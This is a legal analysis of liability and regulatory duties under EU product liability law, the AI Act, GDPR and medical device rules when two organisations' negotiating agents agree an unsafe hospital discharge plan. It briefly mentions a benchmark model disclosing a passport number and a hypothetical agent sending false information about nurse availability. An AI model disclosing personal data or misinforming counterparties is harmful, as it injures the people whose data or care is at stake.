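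The hospital's own breach was a cause of the whole injury, and it chose to let its agent deal with this company, whereas the patient had no say in either. The hospital could also have required the company to carry insurance before their agents began to negotiate. These facts weaken the hospital's possible objection that it is paying for another organisation's carelessness only because it has more money. The objection is stronger when the injured party is a business that chose its counterparties and could have checked their finances. Australian states make a similar distinction, applying several-only liability to many claims over property damage and financial loss but not to personal injury claims.

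## When do the makers of the agents pay without proof of fault?

If neither organisation was negligent, the patient may still have a product liability claim, because a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. This is a form of *strict liability*, which does not depend on proof of fault. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers through the price. But the patient still has to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult when an agent has bargained as its maker intended.

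### The new directive

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, when most products were physical. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules, and Article 4(1) adds software to the list of products. The recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the articles) in the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) include AI systems and software used over the internet, so an agent that the hospital rents online is a product. Article 5 lets any natural person injured by a defective product claim compensation, so the patient needs no contract with anyone.

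The directive applies to products that enter the EU market or first go into use after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the old rules cover only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Older agents stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover standalone software. But if an update or continued learning substantially changes an AI system, the changed system counts as a new product from that date under the recitals. A scheduling tool from 2025 would probably come under the new rules if its maker added the ability to bargain in 2027 and this made it more dangerous in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

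Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) also lists Slovakia as finished, but shows Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still working on their laws in late November. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament adopts it after the deadline.

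### Who counts as a manufacturer?

Suppose the hospital rents its discharge agent from a software supplier, which built it on another company's language model. The monitoring company built its own scheduling agent.

| Party | Role under the directive | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's software supplier | Manufacturer of a product | Article 8(1)(a) |
| Company that made the model | Manufacturer of a component | Article 8(1)(b) |
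| Monitoring company | Manufacturer of a product for its own use | Article 4(10)(c) |
| Hospital | User, not liable under the directive | None |

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a hospital uses another company's AI to detect cancer. The AI is a product when the patient sues its developer, but the hospital provides a service, which the directive does not cover. The institute identifies the user by asking who chose the software, decides when it runs, supplies its input and checks its output. The hospital is the user of the discharge agent because it chose the agent and wrote its mandate.

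Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Retraining the underlying model might be a substantial modification, but writing a mandate probably would not be, because the supplier expects every customer to write one.

The monitoring company's position differs because it made its own agent. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that was made at one Danish hospital and used in a patient's treatment at another under the same public authority. The European Law Institute thinks the same reasoning could cover a company that develops software to provide its own service. It adds that the court has yet to decide whether the reasoning applies when the software and the service are closely interwoven, as they are when an agent decides how often nurses check on a patient.

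If *Veedfald* does apply, the company could be strictly liable for its mandate. The company wrote both the program and the mandate, so a court could treat the missing rule about discharge dates as a defect in its product. The hospital left out the same rule, but as a customer, so the patient would have to prove that the hospital was careless. It is hard to justify treating the same omission differently just because the company built its agent and the hospital rented one.

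The company that made the language model will probably not have to pay. It is liable only if the model was defective and made the agent defective. Under Article 11(1)(f), it also escapes liability if it proves that the problem came from the supplier's design for the agent. If the supplier had used a free open-source model from volunteers, the directive would not apply to them, but the supplier would still be liable for defects in the model.

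### Is an agent that bargains as designed defective?

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals refer to the expectations of the public at large, so defectiveness does not depend on the patient's own hopes or the terms of the hospital's contract.

The supplier would argue that its agent worked, because it stayed within the mandate and made the kind of trade the hospital wanted from a negotiating agent. The hospital's cardiologists knew which combinations were unsafe, and nobody had told the supplier.

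This argument would defeat a claim that the agent malfunctioned, but a product can work as designed and still have an unsafe design. The recitals count some misuse as foreseeable use, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A manager who fills in a limit for each term but forgets a rule connecting two of them has had a similar lapse, which a supplier of discharge software should expect. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning in the manual about dangerous combinations would not be enough.

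The supplier's liability therefore depends heavily on the software's settings. If the supplier sold the agent for hospital discharge but it accepted only one limit per term, a court would probably find it defective, because the hospital could not have entered the missing rule. The supplier would have a good defence if the agent let hospitals link terms and prompted a clinician to approve the riskiest permitted plan before first use. Under Article 7(3), the existence of a rival's safer agent is not enough by itself to prove a defect.

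If the hospital had adapted a general purchasing agent to arrange care, the court would also have to decide whether the supplier should have foreseen that use. A supplier that advertised the agent to hospitals would find it hard to deny that it foresaw this use.

The directive could also help in some cases where negligence law does not. In the earlier example with 20 negotiable terms, a clinical team might not have been careless in failing to check all 4,845 sets of four. Article 11(1)(e) gives manufacturers a defence only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Under the recitals, that means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer knew. If the medical data existed, a computer could have checked every set, so the supplier could not defend itself by arguing that the search would have been too tedious for people. The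 patient would still have to show that the public may expect such a search.

If nobody had studied the dangerous combination, the defence could succeed and the patient would again bear the loss. Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to do so, while Germany keeps the defence for most products.

### When the danger comes from the other agent

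Article 7(2)(d) is the provision that comes closest to addressing interacting agents. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including by connecting them. The maker of a negotiating agent can expect it to negotiate often with other agents. The maker therefore cannot defend the agent by showing that it was safe until it dealt with another company's agent. Like the hospital, the maker could have simulated negotiations beforehand.

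A court still judges each product separately. It can consider how the monitoring company's concession affected the hospital's agent, but the directive makes nobody liable for the combination of the two agents. If the court decides that each agent was as safe as the public could expect, even allowing for the agents it was likely to interact with, the patient has no claim under the directive, although the two agents together produced the 9% plan.

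The definition of a component seems to offer a way around this. Under Article 4(4), a component can be any item "inter-connected with" a product, and Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform Key Impacts for Tech Companies* calls the inclusion of connected products a crucial change. Article 8(1) makes a manufacturer liable for defective components that it allowed others to connect. Read literally, these provisions could make the monitoring company's agent a component of the hospital's agent while the two exchange messages.

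The recitals prevent most claims of this kind. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. Supporting the A2A protocol would therefore not make the supplier liable for every defective agent that contacts its own. The supplier might be liable if it presented a partner's agent as part of its product. Even then, the patient would have to show that the partner's agent was defective, so this argument does not help a patient harmed by a dangerous agreement between two agents that are not defective.

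### Proving the defect

Under Article 10(1), the patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but other provisions make this easier. Once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court must presume under Article 10(2) that the product was defective. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who sues only the supplier may have to rely on national procedural law to get the hospital's records.

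The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage. Neither agent obviously malfunctioned. Safety rules for medical devices might support the second ground if they cover these agents. The recitals also mention products that cannot log their operation as the law requires.

Under Article 10(4), if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The recitals mention machine learning and say that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's aim of a uniform standard. Defendants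 can rebut all these presumptions.

This would help a patient injured by an opaque system that nobody could rerun. It matters less in the hospital case, where the main dispute is about how much safety people may expect from software that trades medical terms.

Causation is easier to prove. Once the patient has established a defect, Article 10(3) requires courts to presume the causal link if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. Unnoticed deterioration at home is typical if the defect was that the agent could not link the interval between checks to the discharge date. The European Law Institute warns that causation can be hard to prove when software only prompted a person to make the harmful decision. The makers cannot raise that objection here because no person accepted this plan before it took effect.

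### Paying for other people's mistakes

If a court finds that only the hospital's agent was defective, the agent's supplier owes the patient the full €400,000. Under Article 13(1), a careless mandate from the hospital or the monitoring company's agreement to infrequent checks does not reduce that sum. Only fault by the patient, or by someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce it. Article 15 also prevents the supplier from limiting its liability to the patient through its contract with the hospital.

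If both agents were defective, Article 12(1) makes the supplier and the monitoring company jointly and severally liable. Whichever company pays can seek a share from the other under Article 14. It can also pursue the hospital if national law allows, though it would usually have to prove that the hospital was negligent.

As an exception, a small software company can agree in advance with a manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from it if the component it supplies is defective. This could help a start-up that supplies part of an agent, but it does not affect what the patient can recover.

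If no one is liable under the directive, or the liable parties are insolvent, Article 8(5) allows but does not require a member state to compensate victims through a special scheme. Wolf Theiss report that Slovakia has not created one.

### Losses the directive does not cover

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. Under the recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination cannot by themselves support a claim.

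Most of the losses described earlier therefore fall outside the directive. Heyneman could not use it to recover the money he paid to attend Davos, and a seller could not use it to recover the money lost when a weaker agent accepted a low price. A person whose agent lost a negotiation for a loan would have no claim under it, even if the lender's agent had discriminated. The Gemma model in Liu's benchmark disclosed a passport number but did not destroy it, so a real owner would have to rely on data protection law. The heart patient's injury is unusual among these cases because it is physical.

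### England and the United States

An English patient would probably have no strict liability claim against the supplier. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods or electricity", and English courts have tended to treat software on its own as neither. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), one Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program counts as goods but the program alone does not. A hospital that rents an agent over the internet receives no disk. The patient might have a claim if the agent were part of a physical product, such as a defective heart monitor. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive, so a patient in Belfast could have a claim that a patient in London lacks.

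American law varies by state. The European Law Institute reports that US courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. It cites *K.G.M.*, in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the defective or negligent design of their platforms.

Even where software counts as a product, the American *component-parts doctrine* would make this patient's claim difficult. Under section 5 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the maker of a part is liable if the part is defective. It can also be liable if it substantially helped integrate the part into a larger product and that integration made the larger product defective. The doctrine protects a company that sells ordinary valves to a boiler manufacturer whose design is dangerous. The injured person can sue the boiler manufacturer instead.

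The doctrine assumes that someone chose the parts in advance and combined them into a product. The two agents came together only when they began exchanging messages, and neither maker had chosen the other's agent. If neither agent was defective, both makers would be protected as component suppliers, and the patient would have no one in the boiler manufacturer's position to sue.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Air & Liquid Systems v DeVries* (2019) comes closer to this problem. The case concerned navy equipment that needed asbestos parts from other companies. The court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part, the manufacturer has reason to know the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. A negotiating agent similarly cannot do its job alone. But the decision applies only to maritime law and creates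 a duty to warn. A general warning might not have stopped the hospital from leaving a rule out of its mandate.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. It would have helped people who had to prove fault by giving them access to evidence and easing their burden of proof. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The law firm Wolf Theiss now describes the product liability directive as the EU's main no-fault system for harm from AI.

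The withdrawal leaves the patient with more help against the supplier than against the hospital. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions help a patient who sues the supplier, while a negligence claim against the hospital depends on national rules of evidence. This is unfortunate because the hospital's carelessness is probably easier to prove than a defect in its agent. Even under the withdrawn proposal, the patient would have had to prove that the hospital was at fault. The European Law Institute notes that one way to prove fault may be to show that an organisation failed to meet its obligations under the EU AI Act.

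## What do EU rules require of each organisation that deploys an agent?

The EU's AI Act sets duties for organisations that make or use AI, and authorities can fine those that break them. The Act gives an injured person no claim for compensation, but it could still help the heart patient, because a court may treat a broken duty as evidence that the hospital or the monitoring company was careless.

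The Act divides these duties between two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. The software supplier is the provider of the discharge agent, and the hospital is its deployer. The monitoring company built its agent for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act treats an agent and a language model from another company as separate objects, each with its own rules.

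### The duties start in 2027 and 2028

The most demanding duties apply only to *high-risk* systems and have not taken effect yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, meaning those intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Legislators postponed both dates because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

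Many agents will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of an agent before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Replacing the language model inside the agent might well count as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

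Some lighter rules already apply. Organisations must support their staff in learning about AI, and they must not use it for harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This disclosure rule does not help a patient whose care is decided by two agents messaging each other.

### Is a discharge or scheduling agent high-risk?

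A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, unless a narrow exemption applies. Device law determines whether either agent is a medical device.

The most relevant entry on the list is point 5(a), which covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who can receive essential public services, including healthcare. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that distributes limited hours of home care, and treat the level of service a person receives as part of eligibility. A system that decides how often a nurse checks on a patient could therefore fall under point 5(a).

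Point 5(d) covers emergency calls and triage. The Commission says it does not cover software that estimates healing times for bed management or software that schedules medical appointments. These examples show only that such software is not emergency triage, though the makers of the two agents would probably cite them. Neither example involves a system that decides when a patient goes home or how much care they get afterwards.

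| Route to high-risk status | Hospital's discharge agent | Company's scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated product or safety component | Depends on device law | Depends on device law |
| Public services, point 5(a) | Possibly, in a public hospital | Probably, when it works for a public hospital |
| Emergency triage, point 5(d) | No | No |

Whether point 5(a) applies depends on who runs the hospital. If a private hospital treats the patient on its own account, the same two agents can agree on the same 9% plan and neither falls under point 5(a). This distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the patient faces the same danger in both hospitals.

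A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a doctor to be involved, because classification depends on what the system is for. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but an agent that settles the terms of a patient's care does more than that. A disclaimer is not enough either, because the European Commission would treat a broadly marketed agent as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them.

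The safety-component route could cover the scheduling agent if it were part of a regulated heart monitor. Reducing the number of checks is an efficiency goal, which the amended Act does not count as a safety function. But a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission's example is software that saves energy in a gas appliance but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed.

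Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The Commission's draft reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Public consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### Are two negotiating agents one system?

Two agents might each fall outside the high-risk category but still make a high-risk decision together. For example, a bed-planning tool and an appointment scheduler could between them determine a patient's care. The European Commission's draft would classify several systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This includes agents that interact through linked actions, if those actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The Commission proposes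 this partly to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless.

The two agents jointly produced the discharge plan, which determined one patient's care, but it is unclear whether anyone intended their combined purpose. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents, and the pair of agents has no provider. The patient could argue that both makers intended their agents to settle home care with another organisation's agent. That argument is good if both makers designed their products for hospital discharge, but weak if the hospital adapted a general purchasing agent.

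Even if the patient is right, that would only make both agents high-risk. It would not determine who must carry out the duties. The better reading is that there are two systems and two deployers, each with duties for its own agent. Neither organisation has authority over the other's agent, so nobody deploys the combination. Other provisions also assume separate systems. Annex IV requires providers to document how a system interacts with AI systems that are not part of it, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems.

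Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* argues that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer, where agents interact. This would work well for a company that coordinates several of its own agents. But when two organisations' agents contact each other directly through a protocol such as A2A, there may be no coordinating software, or no one running it.

The European Commission has published little guidance on agents. Its page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category and that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and the page does not discuss agents with different owners. The Commission is preparing guidelines on deployers' duties and on responsibility along the supply chain.

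### Instructions and oversight

If both agents are high-risk and the new rules apply, Article 26 lists the main duties of each deployer. The first is to use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the supplier's manual required hospitals to link the discharge date to the interval between checks, the hospital broke this duty by leaving the rule out. The manual has to describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, so a supplier that knows its agent trades one medical term for another should include a warning of this kind. But the manual covers only the hospital's agent. The monitoring company has its own instructions, and the two sets don't have to match.

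The hospital must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every output, so a hospital might comply even though no doctor read this plan.

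The overseer has power only over the hospital's own agent. A cardiologist in that role can prevent a deal by stopping the agent, but cannot see the other agent's limits or find out whether it would have accepted daily checks. Reversing an output is also harder after the agents have agreed, because contract law may already bind the hospital to the plan, and overriding it could be a breach. The hospital could avoid this by making every agreement conditional on its right to withdraw for medical reasons, but the Act does not expressly require it to do so.

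Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to agents meant to work largely on their own. They similarly criticise the requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, because it depends on having a correct answer to compare with the output. Even if the discharge agent read every medical record correctly and never exceeded a limit, its accuracy score would not measure whether its concessions were safe.

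### Input data

Deployers must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it. The hospital controls the patient's record and the mandate but not the company's offers, although the hospital's agent bases its decisions on them.

An offer is output from one system and input to the other. Article 26(4) does not require the hospital to ensure that the company's offer is suitable, because the hospital does not control it. Nor does it require this of the company, which controls the offer but does not deploy the system that receives it. The article therefore covers each organisation's own data but not the messages between them. If the company's agent sent false information about its nurses' availability, the patient would have to rely on other law.

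### Monitoring, suspension and logs

Deployers must monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may create an unacceptable risk, they must suspend it and inform both the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the Act) and the provider or distributor. They must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health that the system directly or indirectly causes.

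Monitoring could reveal the danger only if someone looks at both terms together. Suppose half of the patients who go home on day 3 have daily checks and half have checks every 48 hours. If the hospital groups its results only by discharge date, it will find that 5.5% of these patients deteriorate. Suppose also that half of the company's patients with 48-hour checks went home on day 3 and half on day 5. If the company groups its results only by check interval, it will find a rate of 6.5%. Neither figure reveals the 9% risk for patients who go home on day 3 and have checks every 48 hours.

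Once the hospital discovers the problem, it can protect its own patients by suspending its agent, but Article 26 does not require it to warn the monitoring company. The company's agent could keep offering 48-hour checks to other hospitals until the authority intervened or someone chose to warn the company. A duty to inform known counterparties would add little work, because each organisation already has the other's contact details.

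Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months. Each organisation therefore has to keep its own agent's logs, but neither has to combine them with the other's. Patients often have several years to bring a claim, so an organisation could delete its logs before a patient does so, unless other laws require it to keep medical records for longer.

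Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Deployers should do the same. A hospital that listed the other company's agent as a connected system, and heart patients as affected people, would have an obvious reason to ask what the two agents could agree on. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in untraceable ways cannot currently comply with the Act. That would not have barred these two agents, because neither had changed its behaviour.

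### Assessing the risks before use

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, so it would cover a public hospital and might cover the monitoring company. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they face, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

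This duty comes closest to making someone consider the plan as a whole. An honest answer to the question about specific harms would include the possible results of the negotiation, and a clinician could then identify the worst one. But each organisation assesses its own use of its own system, and neither has to show its assessment to the other. The hospital may also rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, so it might not do a new one when its agent begins dealing with a new company.

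Both organisations have to notify the authority of their results. An official could in principle compare the two assessments and notice that neither mentions the link between discharge and monitoring, but the Act does not require anyone to make that comparison.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. As under the product liability directive, writing a mandate would not normally have this effect. However, a deployer might take on the provider's duties if it used a general purchasing agent to arrange patients' care and the supplier had clearly excluded medical uses.

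The hospital would then have to meet design requirements for software it did not write. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A hospital that ignores such a restriction could therefore have to meet the requirements with little of the information it needs.

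Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies its components, tools or services. The agreement must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. For example, the discharge agent's supplier needs an agreement with the company that made the language model. No similar rule applies to two deployers whose agents negotiate.

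Article 25(4) would cover the monitoring company's agent only on a strained reading, in which that agent is a "service" that the hospital's agent uses. The reading is strained because the company is bargaining with the hospital, not supplying part of its software. It would also require the company to give the supplier of the hospital's agent information that the company may need to keep secret in order to bargain. The two organisations could agree to share only their medical safety rules and keep their commercial limits private, but Article 25 does not require such an agreement.

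### Who explains the plan?

Deployers of Annex III systems that make or support decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The hospital and the company could each notify the patient about its own agent, and neither would have to mention that the two agents had negotiated.

Article 86 also lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects that person in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

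Each organisation could explain what its agent conceded and what it gained in return. The patient could combine these explanations to learn how the plan came about, but would not learn why anyone thought it was safe, because nobody had considered that. An honest organisation would have to admit this in its explanation, and the admission would be useful evidence in a negligence claim.

Articles 27 and 86 and the duty to inform patients apply only to Annex III systems, so a patient has none of these protections under the AI Act if an agent is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. That patient has less right to an explanation than someone who applies for a loan.

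### The SCHUFA judgment

Data protection law already has rules for decisions that more than one organisation helps to make. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by arguing that the lender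 made the decision, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had not made. The European Commission similarly treats a credit-scoring system as high-risk under the AI Act even when another company uses the scores.

The hospital and the company could each make the same argument, that the other made the dangerous decision. The court's reasoning would make this difficult, because each agent's concession had a decisive effect on the plan and no person considered the plan before it took effect. *SCHUFA* differs in that the score preceded the loan decision, whereas the two agents responded to each other. But the risk of a gap in protection is at least as great when each organisation can attribute the decision to the other.

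If Article 22 applies, the organisations needed a specific legal ground for the plan, because their agents used health data. Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires suitable safeguards. Without one of these grounds, the plan was unlawful regardless of its medical risk.

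The patient would also have a right to information about how the decision was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The hospital could similarly explain what its agent would have done if the company had offered daily checks, without publishing the agent's entire mandate.

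### Joint controllers

In data protection law, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. Two organisations are *joint controllers* if they make these decisions together. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, they must agree who performs which duties and make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. The patient can exercise data protection rights against either of them, whatever they have agreed.

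Organisations can be joint controllers without sharing every decision. In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), an online shop added Facebook's "Like" button to its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court of Justice held that the two companies were jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, partly because both benefited commercially. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also recognises joint control when two organisations' decisions complement each other and the processing would be impossible without both.

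The hospital and the company would probably be joint controllers for the negotiation, because both chose to have agents use the patient's data to arrange one discharge plan and each gained something from it. Their opposing interests on the terms should not prevent joint control, because they shared the purpose of sending the patient home with monitoring. The hospital alone would control its ward records, and the company its nurses' schedules.

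This is a better model for negotiating agents than the separate duties in the AI Act. It makes the organisations settle their responsibilities in advance, and the patient can turn to either of them without first finding out which agent made which offer. But it does not require them to check whether their medical limits are safe together, so even a good data protection agreement could leave out the rule that would have protected the patient.

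### Fines and compensation

An organisation that breaches Article 26 of the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might pay nothing. Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the patient would not receive any of the fine.

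A breach could still support a claim under other law. In Germany, for example, a person who breaks a statute may have to compensate someone the statute was meant to protect. Courts would have to decide whether each duty in the AI Act is meant to protect others. The patient could not bring such a claim for an injury that happened before the relevant duties applied, because there would have been no duty to breach.

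The GDPR already applies, and Article 82 lets a person claim compensation for damage caused by an infringement. If several controllers are involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it, and one that pays in full can claim the others' shares from them. The Court of Justice held in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21, 2023) that a controller's fault is presumed, so the hospital and the company would each have to prove that they were not responsible.

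The patient could argue that the unlawful automated decision caused the injury, because the clinicians on either side would have refused the plan. The GDPR's recitals mention physical damage, which helps this argument. But courts usually apply Article 82 to privacy cases, and compensating a medical injury would extend it well beyond them. A court might decide that the loss came from poor medical planning rather than misuse of data.

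The claim also depends on there being an infringement. If the patient had given valid explicit consent, and both organisations had offered a human review and complied with the rest of the GDPR, the patient would have no claim under Article 82, even though the plan would have been just as dangerous. The patient would again have to prove negligence or a defective product.

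## What do medical device rules require when devices from different makers act together?

Under the AI Act, each organisation has duties for its own agent, but nobody has duties for how the two agents act together. Medical device law has dealt with this problem for longer, because many treatments depend on separately made products working together. The most detailed rules are American and cover automated insulin delivery, in which a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump may come from three companies. The EU has broader rules for combinations of devices. If the two hospital agents count as medical devices, these rules could considerably strengthen the patient's claim against their makers.

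### Three products, one dose

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much insulin can kill them. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. The twiist system, for example, combines Sequel Med Tech's pump with Tidepool's algorithm and a sensor from Abbott.

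An error that is tolerable in one product can grow as it passes through the next. Suppose a person's glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The correct dose is 2 units. If the sensor reads 15% too high, at 230, the algorithm calculates 2.75 units. If the pump then delivers 5% too much, the person gets about 2.9 units, 44% more than they need. A real algorithm recalculates every few minutes and can hold back later insulin, but its maker still has to know how inaccurate the other companies' products can be.

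The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the sensor, the algorithm and the pump as separate types of device. It created the three categories in 2018 and 2019, after applications from Dexcom for a sensor and from Tandem Diabetes Care for a pump and an algorithm. A product of any of these types belongs to class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, if it meets the *special controls*, which are safety requirements written for that type. A product that does not meet them falls into class III and normally needs the FDA's most demanding approval.

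### What the FDA requires of each maker

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets minimum accuracy for the sensor. For readings above 180 mg/dL, the maker needs strong statistical evidence that more than 80% are within 15% of a laboratory measurement and more than 99% are within 40%. The sensor must also send its readings securely, without gaps long enough to keep connected devices from working as intended.

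The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) gives the algorithm the strictest rules about the devices it connects to. Its maker must specify how well a sensor or pump has to perform before it can connect, and have a strategy for ensuring that connected products meet the specification. The algorithm may take readings only from sensors cleared under the sensor rule and command only pumps cleared under the pump rule, unless the FDA accepts another type. The label must name the compatible products and describe the configurations in which people can use them.

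The algorithm and the pump each need a tested interface specification. Each specification must cover secure pairing, reliable data transmission and the sharing of status information, such as how much insulin is left. Each product must also keep working safely when it receives data outside the specified range. Each maker needs a process for sharing its specification and checking that connected products implement it correctly.

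Shared specifications greatly reduce testing. Four sensors, three algorithms and five pumps are only 12 products, but they can be combined into 60 systems. A pump maker can do much of its testing against the specification instead of repeating it for every system, although the algorithm's maker must still decide which configurations to support.

If the connection fails, treatment must stay safe. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) gives the example of a pump that returns to a safe, pre-programmed delivery rate. The makers of the pump and the algorithm must also test their products to show that they can handle commands, malfunctions and blockages during the interruption. Both products must record critical events, partly because the FDA sees a risk to patients if nobody can find the source of a dosing error.

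Finally, the algorithm's maker must have a detailed plan for dividing reports of harm, complaints and investigations with the makers of connected devices after sale. Suppose a user complains to the pump maker about repeated low glucose at night. The pump delivered every dose correctly, so its maker might close the complaint. If the algorithm's maker also receives the complaint, an engineer can compare the doses with the sensor's readings and may find that the readings were too high. The sensor rule doesn't require such a plan, so the algorithm's maker may need a contract to get the sensor maker's help.

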